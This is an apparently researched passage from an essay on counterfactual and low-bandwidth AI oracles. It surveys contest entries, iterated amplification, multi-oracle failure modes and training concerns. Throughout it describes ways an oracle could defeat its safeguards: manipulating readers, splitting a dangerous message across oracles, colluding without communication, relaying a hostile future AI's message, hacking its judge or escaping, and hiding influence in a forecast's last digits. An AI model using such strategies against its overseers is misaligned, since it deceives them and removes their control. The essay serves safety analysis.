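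Some entrants avoided this problem by choosing tasks that a program can check. One proposed asking for a proof of an important theorem, written in a language that a theorem prover can verify. The oracle loses a point if the proof fails, and nobody has to do the mathematics after an erasure. The oracle could still exploit a bug in the prover, so the entrant suggested using several provers. James Miller proposed asking for a program that estimates how long mice with different cancers would live after different treatments. A checker would run it on the records of 100 previously treated mice, so nobody would have to wait for new results. The score would also favor shorter programs, which would stop the oracle from submitting a copy of itself.

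### Pointing people to the right place

The best low-bandwidth entries use the oracle to choose what people examine, and people do the rest of the work. William_S proposed using an oracle to criticise a plan for building a safe AI. People list lines of thought about what might be wrong with the plan, and the oracle picks one. As with Armstrong's research projects, people judge the pick against a random one, after thinking about both for a fixed period. A line of thought that revealed a fatal flaw would count as very useful.

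The oracle can direct attention only to a problem that somebody has already listed in some form, and it earns no reward for pointing to a flaw that takes longer than the fixed period to understand. After the contest closed, John Maxwell proposed a way around the first limit. The oracle would highlight up to three paragraphs from a large collection of computer-science papers and forum posts, and people would look for an analogy between those paragraphs and the plan. Choosing three paragraphs from a collection of a million would convey about 57 bits, compared with five bits for choosing from a list of 32 lines of thought.

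Wei Dai proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle to find the most serious bug in a program. Each answer is a location in the code and a type of bug, such as a buffer overflow or insecure cryptography. Experts search that location for that type of bug, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a bug they find. This is one of the easier entries to score because experts can check the answer directly. A participant added that existing tools for locating faults could first narrow the list of locations. Wei Dai acknowledged that people could use the bugs for attack as well as defence.

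In Wei Dai's winning entry, "Pre-Crime 2", the oracle names the place where police should look for evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. Its answer consists of geographic coordinates and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. Police search that place and, if they find enough evidence, search whoever is implicated more intrusively. The oracle's reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be. Wei Dai thought this could support a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe.

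This answer contains far more information than the phrase "low bandwidth" suggests. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, or 5.1 trillion 10-metre squares. Choosing one of them conveys log₂(5.1 × 10¹²), or about 42 bits, and choosing from a list of 16 places to look adds another four. Armstrong and O'Rourke use five bits as their example of the longest message that people are confident is safe.

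| Question | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and O'Rourke's illustration | 32 | 5 |
| Most serious bug in a million lines of code, with four types of bug | 4 million | 22 |
| Most serious crime, before the list of places to look | 5.1 trillion | 42 |
| Which of 1,000 neighbourhoods to evacuate | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 |

The last row is another of Wei Dai's entries, in which the oracle lists every neighbourhood that people should evacuate before the next natural disasters. Each neighbourhood adds one bit to the answer, since it can be on the list or off it.

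People couldn't get around a five-bit limit in the crime search by asking several oracles for five bits each, because they would have to settle each oracle's reward before asking the next one. The first five bits would narrow the search to one thirty-second of the Earth's surface, and nobody could tell whether the crime was in that area until they had found it.

The number of bits in a map reference overstates the danger in one respect, because a map reference is too short to contain an argument, and police would need to know a code to find a message in it. But the oracle chooses whose home they enter, and it is rewarded for finding a serious crime rather than preventing one. If a raid on a nervous armed group would provoke something worse than the group had planned, a good predictor might send the police there. Restricting the search to one district would reduce the number of bits but not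 remove this incentive.

Other entries had weaker rewards. Miller proposed letting an oracle choose up to seven elements and compounds, with the percentage of each. People would try to make a new patentable material from them and auction the rights, and the oracle's reward would rise with the price. Donald Hobson replied that the oracle could invent something obviously very dangerous, so that several governments would bid to keep it out of each other's hands. Wei Dai's entry on choosing a course of action, which the hostile-AI example had already put in doubt, had an equally open-ended reward. He remarked that it more or less included all his other low-bandwidth entries.

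### evhub's plan to build iterated amplification

All the entries that predict human work are limited by the quality of the work people would have done. evhub tried to raise that limit with iterated amplification, an approach associated with Christiano. A person answers a hard question with help from copies of an AI system, and the system is then trained to give the same answer without the person. The person then answers the next question with help from the improved system, so their answers improve too, and the process repeats.

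Suppose officials ask a counterfactual oracle whether their city should build a larger fuel store. Usually they read its answer. After an erasure, an official who hasn't seen that answer works out her own, and may ask the oracle smaller questions, such as what the store would cost or how often it would prevent a shortage. Each smaller question has its own chance of an erasure, after which another person answers it in the same way. An automated system, perhaps a language model, then measures how far the oracle's hidden answer was from the official's.

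In *Contest*, evhub writes the oracle's loss, which it tries to make as small as possible, as

L = d(H(Q|M), M(Q)).

Here M(Q) is the oracle's answer to the question Q, H(Q|M) is the answer of a person who can ask the oracle anything except Q, and d is the distance between the two answers. Suppose the oracle starts out as good as one person working for an hour, and the person asks it ten smaller questions. In the ideal case, the oracle would learn to answer like a person with ten such assistants. After another round, each assistant would have ten assistants of its own.

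Wei Dai asked whether it was safe to consult the oracle after an erasure. A person reads its answers to the smaller questions, and that person's own answer determines the oracle's score on the main question. When asked about the cost of the fuel store, the oracle might reply that nobody can estimate it and that the official should make no recommendation. That reply would be a poor answer about cost, but it would make her final answer easy to predict.

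Christiano replied that the oracle tries to do as well as possible on each question alone, so it has no reason to help with another one. If it did care about its other scores, there would be a problem even without the smaller questions, because it could use one answer to make the next question easy. Wei Dai thought the smaller questions might still make a difference, because the oracle answering the main question might influence the one answering a question inside it by "simulation warfare", in which one AI simulates another so that the second will do what the first wants in case it is inside the simulation. Christiano answered that an oracle that hadn't yet seen its question could do the same to the oracles before it.

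Christiano also thought that this way of arguing was doomed. Wei Dai was asking what an oracle would gain by manipulating people, and assuming that a system trained for a high reward would behave accordingly. Christiano wanted arguments about which systems training would select. Even if manipulation earns no extra reward, training may still produce a system that manipulates. Wei Dai took this as an objection to the whole contest, since Armstrong had asked entrants to reason from the oracle's incentives. Christiano agreed that it was an objection to that kind of reasoning, but thought it was stronger in some cases than in others.

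Another participant found a way for the oracle to score perfectly even if it minimised exactly the distance evhub had specified. It could answer every question with a convincing argument that the reader should give this same argument as their own answer. A person who consulted the oracle on a smaller question would be convinced and repeat the argument, so the distance between the two answers would be zero. Erasure is supposed to prevent this kind of self-fulfilling prediction, but it can still happen here because the person who supplies the correct answer has read some of the oracle's other answers.

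evhub's first remedy was to reward the oracle only when an erasure had also hidden its answers to all the smaller questions. Nobody whose work contributed to the score would then have read anything the oracle wrote. Erasures on that scale would be extremely rare. With one main question, ten smaller ones and an erasure rate of one in ten, all 11 answers would be erased together once in 100 billion attempts.

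Wei Dai's objection was more basic. If the oracle answers none of the smaller questions, people have to answer them all, and the number grows exponentially. With ten smaller questions for every question, there are 1,111 questions three levels down and 1,111,111 six levels down. At an hour each, the latter would take one person about 600 working years. People would run out of resources before finishing, so the oracle's best prediction would be whatever unfinished answer they had reached by then. evhub had suggested raising the chance of erasure, or the size of the reward, at deeper levels, so that most of the expected reward came from complete erasures. Wei Dai replied that complete erasures no longer made sense as a target. He thought it would be simpler to predict what some people would write after thinking normally for a while, as in his forum entry, and couldn't see what amplification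 added. evhub conceded the point.

evhub then proposed making the questions compete. The oracle's loss on each erased question would be its distance from the person's answer, minus the average distance on the other erased questions in the same tree. If the distances on three questions were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the losses would be −0.3, 0 and 0.3. They always add up to zero, so copies of the oracle couldn't all gain by cooperating to make people's answers more predictable.

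He immediately pointed out why this would change nothing in practice. The average he subtracts doesn't depend on the oracle's answer to the question being scored. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, adjusts the network in the direction that reduces its loss, and subtracting a number the answer can't affect doesn't change that direction. Training would therefore produce the same system with or without the correction, whether that system cared about one answer or all of them. The correction could help only if people had another way to make an oracle pursue exactly the loss they had written down, and evhub had said in his original entry that he had no guarantee of that.

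## What fails when several oracles or a hostile future AI are involved

The safety arguments for both designs concern a single oracle that answers a single question. But anyone who owned a useful oracle would want to ask it many questions, and other people would build their own. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn of two ways a second oracle can undo the protection, and people later identified several more in online discussions.

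### Asking again after an erasure

Suppose that when an erasure hides an answer officials needed, they naturally turn to another oracle. Call the oracles A and B, and their erasures E₁ and E₂. The officials want A to report E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if nobody reads either answer. But A is rewarded whenever E₁ happens, and in most of those cases the officials go on to read B's answer. A therefore reports E(F | E₁), which averages over the cases where they read B's answer and the cases where they don't.

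The two numbers can be far apart. In the earlier dam example, the risk is 80% if nobody reads a forecast and 0.8 − 0.6p after a forecast of p. B earns a reward only when both erasures happen, so it reports 80%, and engineers who read that bring the risk down to 32%. With an erasure rate of one in ten, A's best answer is 0.9 × 32% + 0.1 × 80%, or 36.8%.

In nine episodes out of ten, the engineers read A's answer and don't consult B. They see 36.8% and make fewer repairs, so the dam has a 58% chance of failing instead of 32%. The officials' practice of asking again, even in only one episode in ten, makes the answers they read in the other nine misleading.

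In an online discussion, *What is the risk of asking a counterfactual oracle a …*, a participant doubts that asking again does any harm. The participant imagines a project that succeeds unless somebody tells its owner it will fail. B forecasts success, so the project succeeds whether or not the owner reads B's answer, and A forecasts success too. This is correct for that project because B's answer doesn't change the outcome, but in the dam example it does. The participant also notes that asking a limited number of times has no advantage over lowering the erasure rate. Two oracles with erasure rates of 10% leave officials without an answer once in 100 episodes, the same as one oracle with a rate of 1%.

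Oracle A can make this mistake without being intelligent, because it only has to learn what usually happens after an erasure. Neither oracle gains anything by manipulating people, so the damage is limited to bad forecasts.

### Two short answers that make a long one

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other case does involve manipulation. People are sure that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They could ask oracle A for the first five bits and oracle B for the last five. They could check all 32 messages each oracle might send, but they would still read one of 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked. If one of those combinations would persuade them to release both oracles, A and B could each supply half of it.

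Neither oracle gains by supplying its half of a dangerous message alone. Suppose an honest half has an expected reward of 0.6, escaping earns 1, and a dangerous half that the other oracle doesn't complete earns 0. Oracle A then does better by supplying its dangerous half only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to do the same. If several dangerous messages would work, the oracles also have to pick the same one. Coordinating this way seems to require two very capable oracles, each with a good model of the other.

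It becomes much easier if B sees A's half before replying, because B then only has to finish the message, and A can predict that it will. Armstrong later pointed out that a sequence of any number of low-bandwidth oracles has this weakness, as long as the hostile result arrives before any of their episodes ends.

The paper's remedy is to check each part, reward the oracle for it and shut that oracle down before asking for the next part. Suppose a fuel pipeline has 1,024 sections, divided into 32 stretches of 32, and one section is leaking. Oracle A names a stretch. Engineers measure the pressure at both ends of it, confirm that it is losing fuel, and settle A's reward before asking oracle B which of its 32 sections has the leak. A can't gain from B's answer because A's episode is already over.

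The remedy works only when the value of a partial answer can be measured on its own. Engineers can test a stretch of pipe, for example, but they can't measure the value of half a password or half a sentence.

One contest entrant tried to avoid checking every part by combining the two designs. Each oracle picks from a short list but earns a reward only if its answer is erased, and people run the oracles in sequence until an erasure happens. With a 1% erasure rate, people would read ten answers in a row about 90% of the time, for a total of 50 bits. No oracle gains from the combined message, because each one's reward is fixed at zero before people read its answer. The entrant didn't claim that this was safer than the original design, and a 50-bit message gives up the protection of a short list, so all the safety comes from the rewards.

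### The bucket chain

In cousin_it's contest entry, an oracle predicts the useful message its owner would write to herself a week later. cousin_it warned that linking such predictions together would form a bucket chain, a relay that can carry a message from the distant future back to the present. It works like this:

1. In week 1, the owner asks an oracle to predict the message she will write at the end of the week if she never sees its answer.
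2. By the time she writes that message, she has asked a new oracle about week 2 and has probably read its answer. She copies the useful parts into her own message.
3. The correct prediction in week 1 therefore contains news from week 2. If she does this every week, it also contains news from week 3, week 4 and so on.
4. Suppose a hostile AI takes over in week 50. It now writes that week's message, and it writes whatever would lead an earlier reader to build it sooner.
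5. The oracle asked at the start of week 50 predicts this message and the owner reads it. She either passes it on, or builds the AI at once, and then the AI writes the message for week 49. The same thing happens in each earlier week until the message reaches week 1.

Each oracle in this chain correctly predicts what its owner would have received, and the only manipulation is in the text it predicts.

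Armstrong described a version that works with ordinary numbers. Suppose an oracle forecasts the wheat price two days ahead, and a hostile AI takes over tomorrow. If an erasure has hidden the forecast, the AI can find it in the judge's records and trade wheat until the price matches it, which gives the oracle a perfect score. In return, the forecast must contain something that would lead people to build a hostile AI today if they read it. The oracle can benefit from this bargain if the harmful part reduces its accuracy only slightly. A hostile AI built today would fall within the prediction period of an oracle asked yesterday for its own two-day forecast, so that oracle can make the same bargain. Unlike in the relay of messages, the oracles here change their answers to earn higher scores.

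Both versions require each oracle's period to overlap with the next one's, all the way to the takeover. The future AI also has to act for the sake of a world it isn't in. It writes the message or moves the wheat price in the world where an erasure hid the oracle's answer, but the benefit goes to a hostile AI in the world where people read the answer. Philosophers call a similar choice counterfactual mugging. A stranger tosses a coin, it lands tails, and he asks you for $100. He explains that if it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you money. Some decision theories recommend paying anyway and others don't, so a hostile AI might refuse to help. Wei Dai pointed out that the chain depends on the hostile AI's willingness to act this way, while the oracle only has to reason in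 the ordinary way about what will earn it a reward. However, sending one message takes very little effort for an AI that has already taken over.

The oracle in week 1 has to work out for itself what an AI in week 50 would write. A weak predictor would do this badly, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use systems that predict text, argues that a predictor could be dangerous in this way even if it were far from superintelligent. It would only need to understand that superintelligent AIs could exist and might try to do harm. A human researcher doing their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write would also be a bad source of advice.

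The chain can start only in a world that was going to produce a hostile AI anyway, so its effect is to bring the disaster forward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that predictors in general are safe to use if the future was going to be safe, and unsafe otherwise. cousin_it noticed a further problem with counterfactual oracles, whose answers describe the world in which they stay silent. If the people trying to build a safe AI rely on oracles, they will do worse in that world, so a hostile AI is more likely there.

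### Testing the repairs

cousin_it at first concluded that nobody should use oracles that can send long answers. Wei Dai found this too categorical, and between them they worked out a repair. Whenever an erasure hides the answer of an oracle that predicts N days ahead, its owners stop using oracles for N days. In the only world where that oracle earns a reward, no later oracle speaks during its period, so there is nothing to relay. Erasures are rare, so the owners could insure against them and use the payout to compensate their clients. They called this "erasure insurance".

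The share of time the owners would spend in a pause depends on how far ahead the oracles predict. The table gives rough figures for owners who ask one question a day.

| Prediction period | Erasure rate 10% | Erasure rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9% | 1% |
| 7 days | 41% | 7% |
| 30 days | 75% | 23% |

Even with the pause, a hostile AI that arises within the N days without any help from an oracle can still send a message back across that single period. Wei Dai suggested that, after an erasure, people might have enough power to halt research on advanced AI until the period ended. This would take a great deal of power, and everyone else's oracles would have to stop answering as well.

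Armstrong considered changing what the oracle predicts, so that its reward depends on an erasure that hides both its own answer and those of all the other oracles people would otherwise read during its period. This breaks the chain but makes rewards rare. Three independent erasures with a 10% chance each coincide only once in 1,000 episodes. A single random draw that hides all three answers together would bring the rate back to one in ten, if the three owners agreed to share it. Holtman's design, which erases answers only inside a model of the world, could blank any number of screens without making rewards rarer, but its forecasts would be only as good as that model. Every variant requires somebody to know which oracles exist, because one secret oracle would be enough to reconnect the chain.

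Shorter prediction periods make a hostile AI's task harder. If an oracle predicts only a few minutes ahead, an AI would have to arise, take over and reward the oracle within those minutes. Armstrong suggests that people could safely allow longer answers from oracles with shorter periods. He also points out that if even one date falls outside every oracle's period, oracles before that date can't receive anything from after it. But today's safety then depends on everyone keeping to these limits later, and cousin_it expected people to bend them because longer and overlapping periods are more useful.

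Limiting a question to a short period doesn't rule out a hostile AI that already exists, either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats the predictor's probability that one exists as a floor, and asking about anything less likely than that is risky. Suppose the predictor assigns a one-in-1,000 chance to a hostile superintelligence already being at work and able to produce whatever people ask to see. Its owners ask what they will read next month if somebody has published a complete method for making advanced AI safe. If people had only a one-in-a-million chance of writing that in a month, the predictor should rate the hostile AI as about 1,000 times more likely to be the author. Modest questions, such as next week's wheat price, don't have this problem.

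Armstrong's last suggestion is to guard the oracle with a shutdown system. Suppose the oracle earns up to 1 for each week's forecast over a year, but values each week's reward at half that of the week before, so the whole year is worth almost 2. If people shut it down before the year ends, it loses everything. A hostile AI that takes over ten weeks in can offer only the rewards for the remaining weeks, which together are worth about 0.002. For an oracle that had been forecasting well, even a 1% risk of shutdown means an average loss of about 0.02, which is more than the hostile AI can offer. This helps only against oracles that change their answers for a reward. It doesn't prevent the relay of messages, in which every oracle is accurate. Armstrong thought there were ways to reduce the risk but no clean solution.

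### Cooperation without communication

Armstrong later argued that as few as two counterfactual oracles could bring about a hostile AI that nobody would otherwise have built, even without communicating with each other.

When an erasure hides oracle A's answer, people are usually still reading oracle B's. So A could give an answer that leads its readers to build an AI designed to reward B, and B could do the same for A. A's reward doesn't depend on what happens when people read its answer, so it gives up little by helping B.

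Suppose each oracle has a one-in-ten chance of an erasure, an honest forecast earns 0.8, and including something harmful lowers accuracy by 0.01. As a worst case, suppose every harmful answer people read succeeds in creating an AI that looks up the other oracle's hidden answer and gives that oracle 1 if the answer was harmful too and 0 if it was honest. The table shows the reward A can expect after its own erasure.

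| | B answers honestly | B's answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A answers honestly | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| A's answer is harmful | 0.79 | 0.98 |

If A is sure that B will be honest, honesty pays slightly better. But a harmful answer loses A only 0.01 if B is honest and gains it about 0.9 if B also gives a harmful answer, so A does better with a harmful answer once it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that B will give one. Armstrong's argument doesn't establish that oracles would behave like this. That depends on how they reason and on whether the future AI rewards A only for a harmful answer. If it rewarded A whatever A had said, A would do better to stay honest and leave the harmful answer to B.

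The problem remains even if you have only one oracle, because an oracle that merely suspects there are others faces the same choice. Building the oracle to consider only the direct effects of its own answers doesn't solve it either. If B has committed itself to a harmful answer, the right-hand column of the table applies, and such an oracle will pick the harmful answer too.

Armstrong proposed a defence against this bargain. Oracle A first assumes that it, its copies and every oracle that reasons the same way have given blank answers. It works out how B would respond, then chooses its own best answer as though this choice couldn't affect anyone else's reasoning. If A's answer is blank, B has nothing to gain from a harmful one and answers honestly. A then does best by answering honestly too, so the bargain fails.

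The defence fails against an oracle that gives a harmful answer whatever A does, so A has to recognise when B is only pretending to be such an oracle. A also has to assume that it is the oracle in this box. A participant in the discussion asked how anyone could guarantee this for a system that was trained rather than programmed, since a distant superintelligence could be simulating all of its inputs. The defence also assumes that designers can choose how an oracle reasons.

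Others doubt that such cooperation is likely. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that people can readily prevent collusion between question-answering systems. In his account, collusion is easier when the systems are few, similar and able to communicate freely, and when a plot can succeed even if some of them refuse to join. Designers can make it harder by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, letting little information pass between them, and setting some to look for flaws in the others' answers.

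Yudkowsky objects that if 20 systems much smarter than their owners could all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think the owners can keep them from doing so. He thinks the systems would benefit from cooperating unless their goals were almost exact opposites. Drexler replied that people shouldn't dismiss a promising approach because of general claims about smart entities.

The two oracle designs seem to differ on Drexler's conditions. When people split a long answer between low-bandwidth oracles, a dangerous message needs every part, so one honest oracle ruins it and adding more oracles helps. With counterfactual oracles, a single harmful answer that people read can be enough for a plot to succeed, so each extra oracle adds risk. Critics would help there only if they examined each answer before anyone acted on it.

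*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) includes a requirement that hinders strategies that rely on remembering something from one question to the next. This should make it harder for a system to pass a message along in pieces. The requirement wouldn't affect Armstrong's pair, because each can work out the plan from scratch without any memory.

### Ordinary forecasters that learn from one another

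Two oracles can also fail together without trying to cooperate. One participant imagined two oracles, one predicting share prices and the other crop yields, each by simulating the world without itself. Each simulated world still contains the other oracle. Both could then publish numbers that lead to the same hostile AI, which controls shares and crops and so makes both predictions correct. The participant proposed that each oracle delete from its simulation the output of every system that works the way it does, but another participant objected that an oracle would have to recognise those systems.

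Take away the hostile AI and the same loop appears with quite simple forecasters. Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle for petrol shortages and make their own random draws. Drivers react to the average of whatever forecasts they see. As before, the chance of a shortage is 20% if they see none and 0.1 + 0.6p if they see p. When an erasure hides company A's forecast, drivers still see company B's nine times out of ten. A's oracle therefore learns to report

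a = 0.9(0.1 + 0.6b) + 0.1 × 0.2,

where b is B's forecast, and B's oracle learns the same rule with a and b swapped. The two forecasts settle where they agree, at 23.9%. That is close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 25%, which the design was supposed to avoid.

| Arrangement | Forecast each oracle settles on |
|---|---|
| One oracle | 20.0% |
| Two oracles, separate draws, erasure rate 10% | 23.9% |
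| Two oracles, separate draws, erasure rate 1% | 24.9% |
| Ten oracles, separate draws, erasure rate 10% | 25.0% |
| Two oracles, one shared draw | 20.0% |

No oracle here has an incentive to influence drivers, but each has learned from a world shaped by the others' forecasts. In the petrol example, this causes errors of a few percentage points. In the bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all confirm themselves, two such oracles could keep each other's forecasts near 90% if erasures were rare enough, and the bank would probably fail. This could happen with just two competing firms that each adopted the design.

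Researchers have studied the same situation without erasures. Several navigation apps, for example, together affect commuting times through the routes they recommend, so each app's data depends on every app's model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers the case in which each app learns with low regret, meaning that over time it does nearly as well as the best single model would have done on the same data. The combination of models that the apps were using at a randomly chosen past moment will then be close to stable, on average, so no app could do much better with a different model on the data that the combination produces. The apps' recommendations may still confirm one another in a stable combination.

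Competing forecasters also don't always reach stable predictions. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved that several learners predicting the same outcome can reach a stable and optimal result under some conditions, but that their forecasts can become unstable, and even mathematically chaotic, if they update too quickly. For example, two navigation apps might both detect an empty ring road, direct all their users there, detect a jam the next day and direct everyone back.

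The problem with the petrol oracles would be completely fixed if the companies all withheld their forecasts on the same randomly chosen days. This fix needs no theory of how superintelligences reason, but a newcomer with its own forecast could undo it for everyone.

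## Whether machine learning would produce a counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle that already pursues the reward they wrote down. Engineers usually can't write a goal into an AI system. Instead, they train the system by adjusting its parameters, the many numbers inside it, until it does well on a set of examples. Whether training would produce a counterfactual oracle depends on which examples the system learns from and what kinds of system do well on them.

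### Erasures as training examples

In September 2019 Wei Dai described how to choose the training examples, and his conclusion is the title of his post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In supervised learning, a program produces an output from an input, and a formula measures the distance, or loss, between that output and a known correct answer, called the label. Training then adjusts the program's parameters to reduce the loss.

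In the petrol example, an erasure means that the random draw has picked this month as a training example. The label is 1 if there was a shortage and 0 if there wasn't, and training adjusts the oracle to reduce its squared error.

The oracle's output must not influence the label, but people may read the question, since someone often has to work out the answer used as the label. Training has to continue for as long as people use the oracle, so that it can keep up with a changing world. Wei Dai warned that an oracle built with 2019 methods might perform very badly, perhaps harmfully, while adjusting to a change.

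An oracle that learns this way doesn't need a reward. Christiano asked whether a sequence predictor, a program that predicts the next item in a record, could replace Armstrong's reward-seeking oracle, and Armstrong found that it could. In his version, a marker appears in the record whenever an erasure has happened. To answer a question, the program predicts what would come next if the marker had just appeared. It can also predict without the marker, and the difference between the two predictions shows how much the readers' reactions matter. For the petrol shortage, it would give 20% with the marker and 25% without it. The 25% is a self-fulfilling forecast, so predicting without the marker carries the usual danger if there are several such forecasts to choose from.

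One participant in the discussion of Michaël Trazzi's post *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* thought that this translation kept little of the original idea. If erasures are rare, the oracle learns slowly during use, so people would train it in a sealed environment and then leave its parameters almost fixed, as engineers do anyway. The participant also thought that people who could build an oracle that answered perfectly from the first day could probably have specified something much more useful. The reply was that the new part is the random choice of examples, which Christiano had already analysed under another name.

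### Christiano's guarantee

Engineers usually collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then use it. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes two ways this can go wrong. The world can change until the examples are out of date, or the examples can contain coincidences that don't hold elsewhere. A system trained on data from ten years in which every petrol shortage followed a strike might miss one that follows a flood.

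His remedy, counterfactual oversight, is to label a random sample of the real cases, chosen only after the system has answered. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, its answers in training are a random sample of all its answers. It therefore can't behave well in training and badly in use, because it can't tell the two apart when it answers.

Christiano had in mind systems that act for people. Suppose a program schedules a city's fuel deliveries by predicting what an experienced official would order. The city follows the program on most days, but on a few random days the official decides without seeing the program's choice, and her order becomes the training label. Christiano had previously expected that training involving people could only give a sophisticated AI hints about correct behaviour, not help define it. Working through this scheme largely removed the narrower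 versions of that worry.

The guarantee concerns how often something happens, so it gives limited protection. Suppose an oracle starts to give harmful answers. At an erasure rate of 10%, people will read an average of nine before the first one occurs in a training episode, and at 1% they will read 99. That may be acceptable for a fault like exaggeration, which training can then correct, but the guarantee does not protect against a message that frees the oracle the first time anyone reads it. It also covers only the oracle's behaviour. In the simulation with 26 companies, the network gave the same forecasts whether or not people read them, and the forecasts that people read were still wrong.

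Christiano thought the full procedure was excessive for most purposes, and said he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random draw. He valued it as a test case, because if a method that takes fairly few resources works even for extreme systems, people will probably find some method that works for ordinary ones. An oracle as capable as the one Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine would be an extreme system. If officials erased its answers only on Mondays, it could predict when they would be read.

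### Withholding risk scores from patients

Statisticians have proposed the same device for medicine. Hospitals decide whom to treat using risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of illness from facts such as age and blood pressure. When treatment works, the high-risk patients stay healthy, and a new score fitted to their records will underestimate their risk. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients as they would if the score didn't exist, and the next version is fitted to their records alone.

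The paper's main example is the ASPRE score, which estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Aspirin lowers this risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors want to give it only to the women who need it. The score will need updating as the population changes. A careless update would use data from high-risk women who took aspirin because of their scores, and the new score would then underestimate the risk to women like them. The original score may already have some of this error, since doctors may have given aspirin to some of the women in its training data, but the paper assumes the effect is small.

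The paper also argues against settling for a stable score, one that remains correct after doctors act on it. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. A stable score might be 30%, which leads to mild treatment that lowers the risk to 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than a 50% risk warrants. As with the dam forecast, the doctors need to know what would happen if they did nothing extra.

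Doctors can't use the patients who received a score but no treatment as a substitute. Those patients mostly had low scores, so they aren't a random sample, and neither are the months when officials were too busy to read a forecast.

A larger hold-out set makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, for a population of N patients, the total cost need grow no faster than N^(2/3). A simplified calculation shows where such a figure can come from. Suppose hospitals update the score u times and hold out n patients each time. The held-out patients cost un. The other patients lose about N/n because the score learned from only n people, and about N/u because it is out of date between updates. With every constant set to 1, the total

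un + N/n + N/u

is smallest when u and n both equal N^(1/3). For a million patients, that means 100 updates with 100 held-out patients each, or 1% of the population. For eight million, it means 200 updates of 200 patients, or 0.5%. The cost is four times as large for eight times as many people. Any method that leaves a lasting error in the score has a cost that grows in proportion to the population, so a large enough health system does better with a hold-out set. The result assumes that the underlying risks drift gradually and that a more accurate score prevents more illness.

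The same reasoning could help an oracle's owners choose an erasure rate. If they ask more questions, they can erase a smaller share of the answers and still give the oracle more to learn from.

Patients, unlike questions, have a claim to the best available care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that withholding scores from some patients looks ethically doubtful, but argue that the alternatives, never updating a score or updating it without a hold-out set, are often worse because they expose everyone to an inaccurate score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) is more cautious, concluding that more accurate scores for other patients may not justify a hold-out set, particularly without informed consent, and that withholding a score must not expose anyone to an unacceptable risk of harm. If hospitals haven't recorded which treatments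 the scores led to, a hold-out set may be the only workable way to update them.

The medical version supports the statistical part of the counterfactual oracle but not the safety part, because a risk score is a formula with no way to attack its judge. Even with random selection, the scores can still affect held-out patients, because a doctor who has seen hundreds of scores may start treating those patients differently. Similarly, one company's published forecast affected the months from which another company's oracle learned.

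### Several systems that fit the same examples

Training on erased episodes and training on old records can lead to different oracles. Suppose officials have records from before anybody published petrol forecasts. Rubi and Johannes point out that no prediction affected the outcome in such data, so the data can't determine what the system will do once people start reading its answers. Two systems could both fit these records perfectly, yet one might report the 20% that would apply if nobody read its forecast, while the other might report the self-fulfilling forecast of 25%.

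Erasures distinguish the two, but slowly. After an erasure, a forecast of 20% has an expected squared error only 0.0025 lower than a forecast of 25%, while chance typically shifts the difference by about 0.04 in any one month. The better forecast would need about 1,000 erased months to be 98% likely to have the lower total error. For dams like the one in the earlier example, with forecasts of 80% and 50%, about 30 would be enough. So erasures quickly correct a system that badly misjudges its effect on people, but do little to correct one that is only slightly wrong.

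Erasures also can't distinguish some systems from each other at all. Turner objected that the judge is a physical machine, which a capable oracle might attack. Wei Dai asked whether the danger would at least be much smaller if the judge only measured a distance. Christiano argued that gradient descent won't push a system towards hacking its judge, so the worry belongs to inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on or another that scored equally well. An oracle that gave itself a perfect score would receive no further corrections, but neither would any system that interfered with its own training or copied itself to another computer.

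Wei Dai first thought people should want a system that tries to reduce the real distance between its answer and the label, whatever number the judge records, because a system that tried to lower the recorded number would hack the judge if it could. But he noticed that the system could also reduce the real distance by changing the label. For example, if a shortage had a 20% chance of happening, an oracle could forecast 0%, then escape and prevent the shortage. He concluded that the oracle has to reduce the real distance while reasoning as though it had no influence on the label, even if it does, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

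| What the trained system tries to do | Forecast if it can't tamper | What it may do if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Match the label, treating the label as fixed | 20% | The same |
| Match the label by any means | 20% | Change whether the shortage happens |
| Get the lowest loss on the judge's record | 20% | Alter the record |
| Keep its loss low over many episodes | 20%, or a number that makes later months easier | Take control of future questions |

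The first system is unnatural only if one imagines it making plans. An ordinary forecasting program fits the description because it doesn't consider the effects of its output. It is unclear whether a system good enough to answer hard questions would still work that way. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle that ignores all the consequences of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to make training produce one more often.

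They add that predicting the world in which nobody reads the answer isn't enough by itself. They compare the oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman, who knows she is talking about fiction but may still choose the answer that will impress her friends. An oracle could similarly use the last digits of a forecast to influence its readers. Forecasting 0.201 instead of 0.200 adds one millionth to the expected squared error after an erasure, so training would hardly discourage this.

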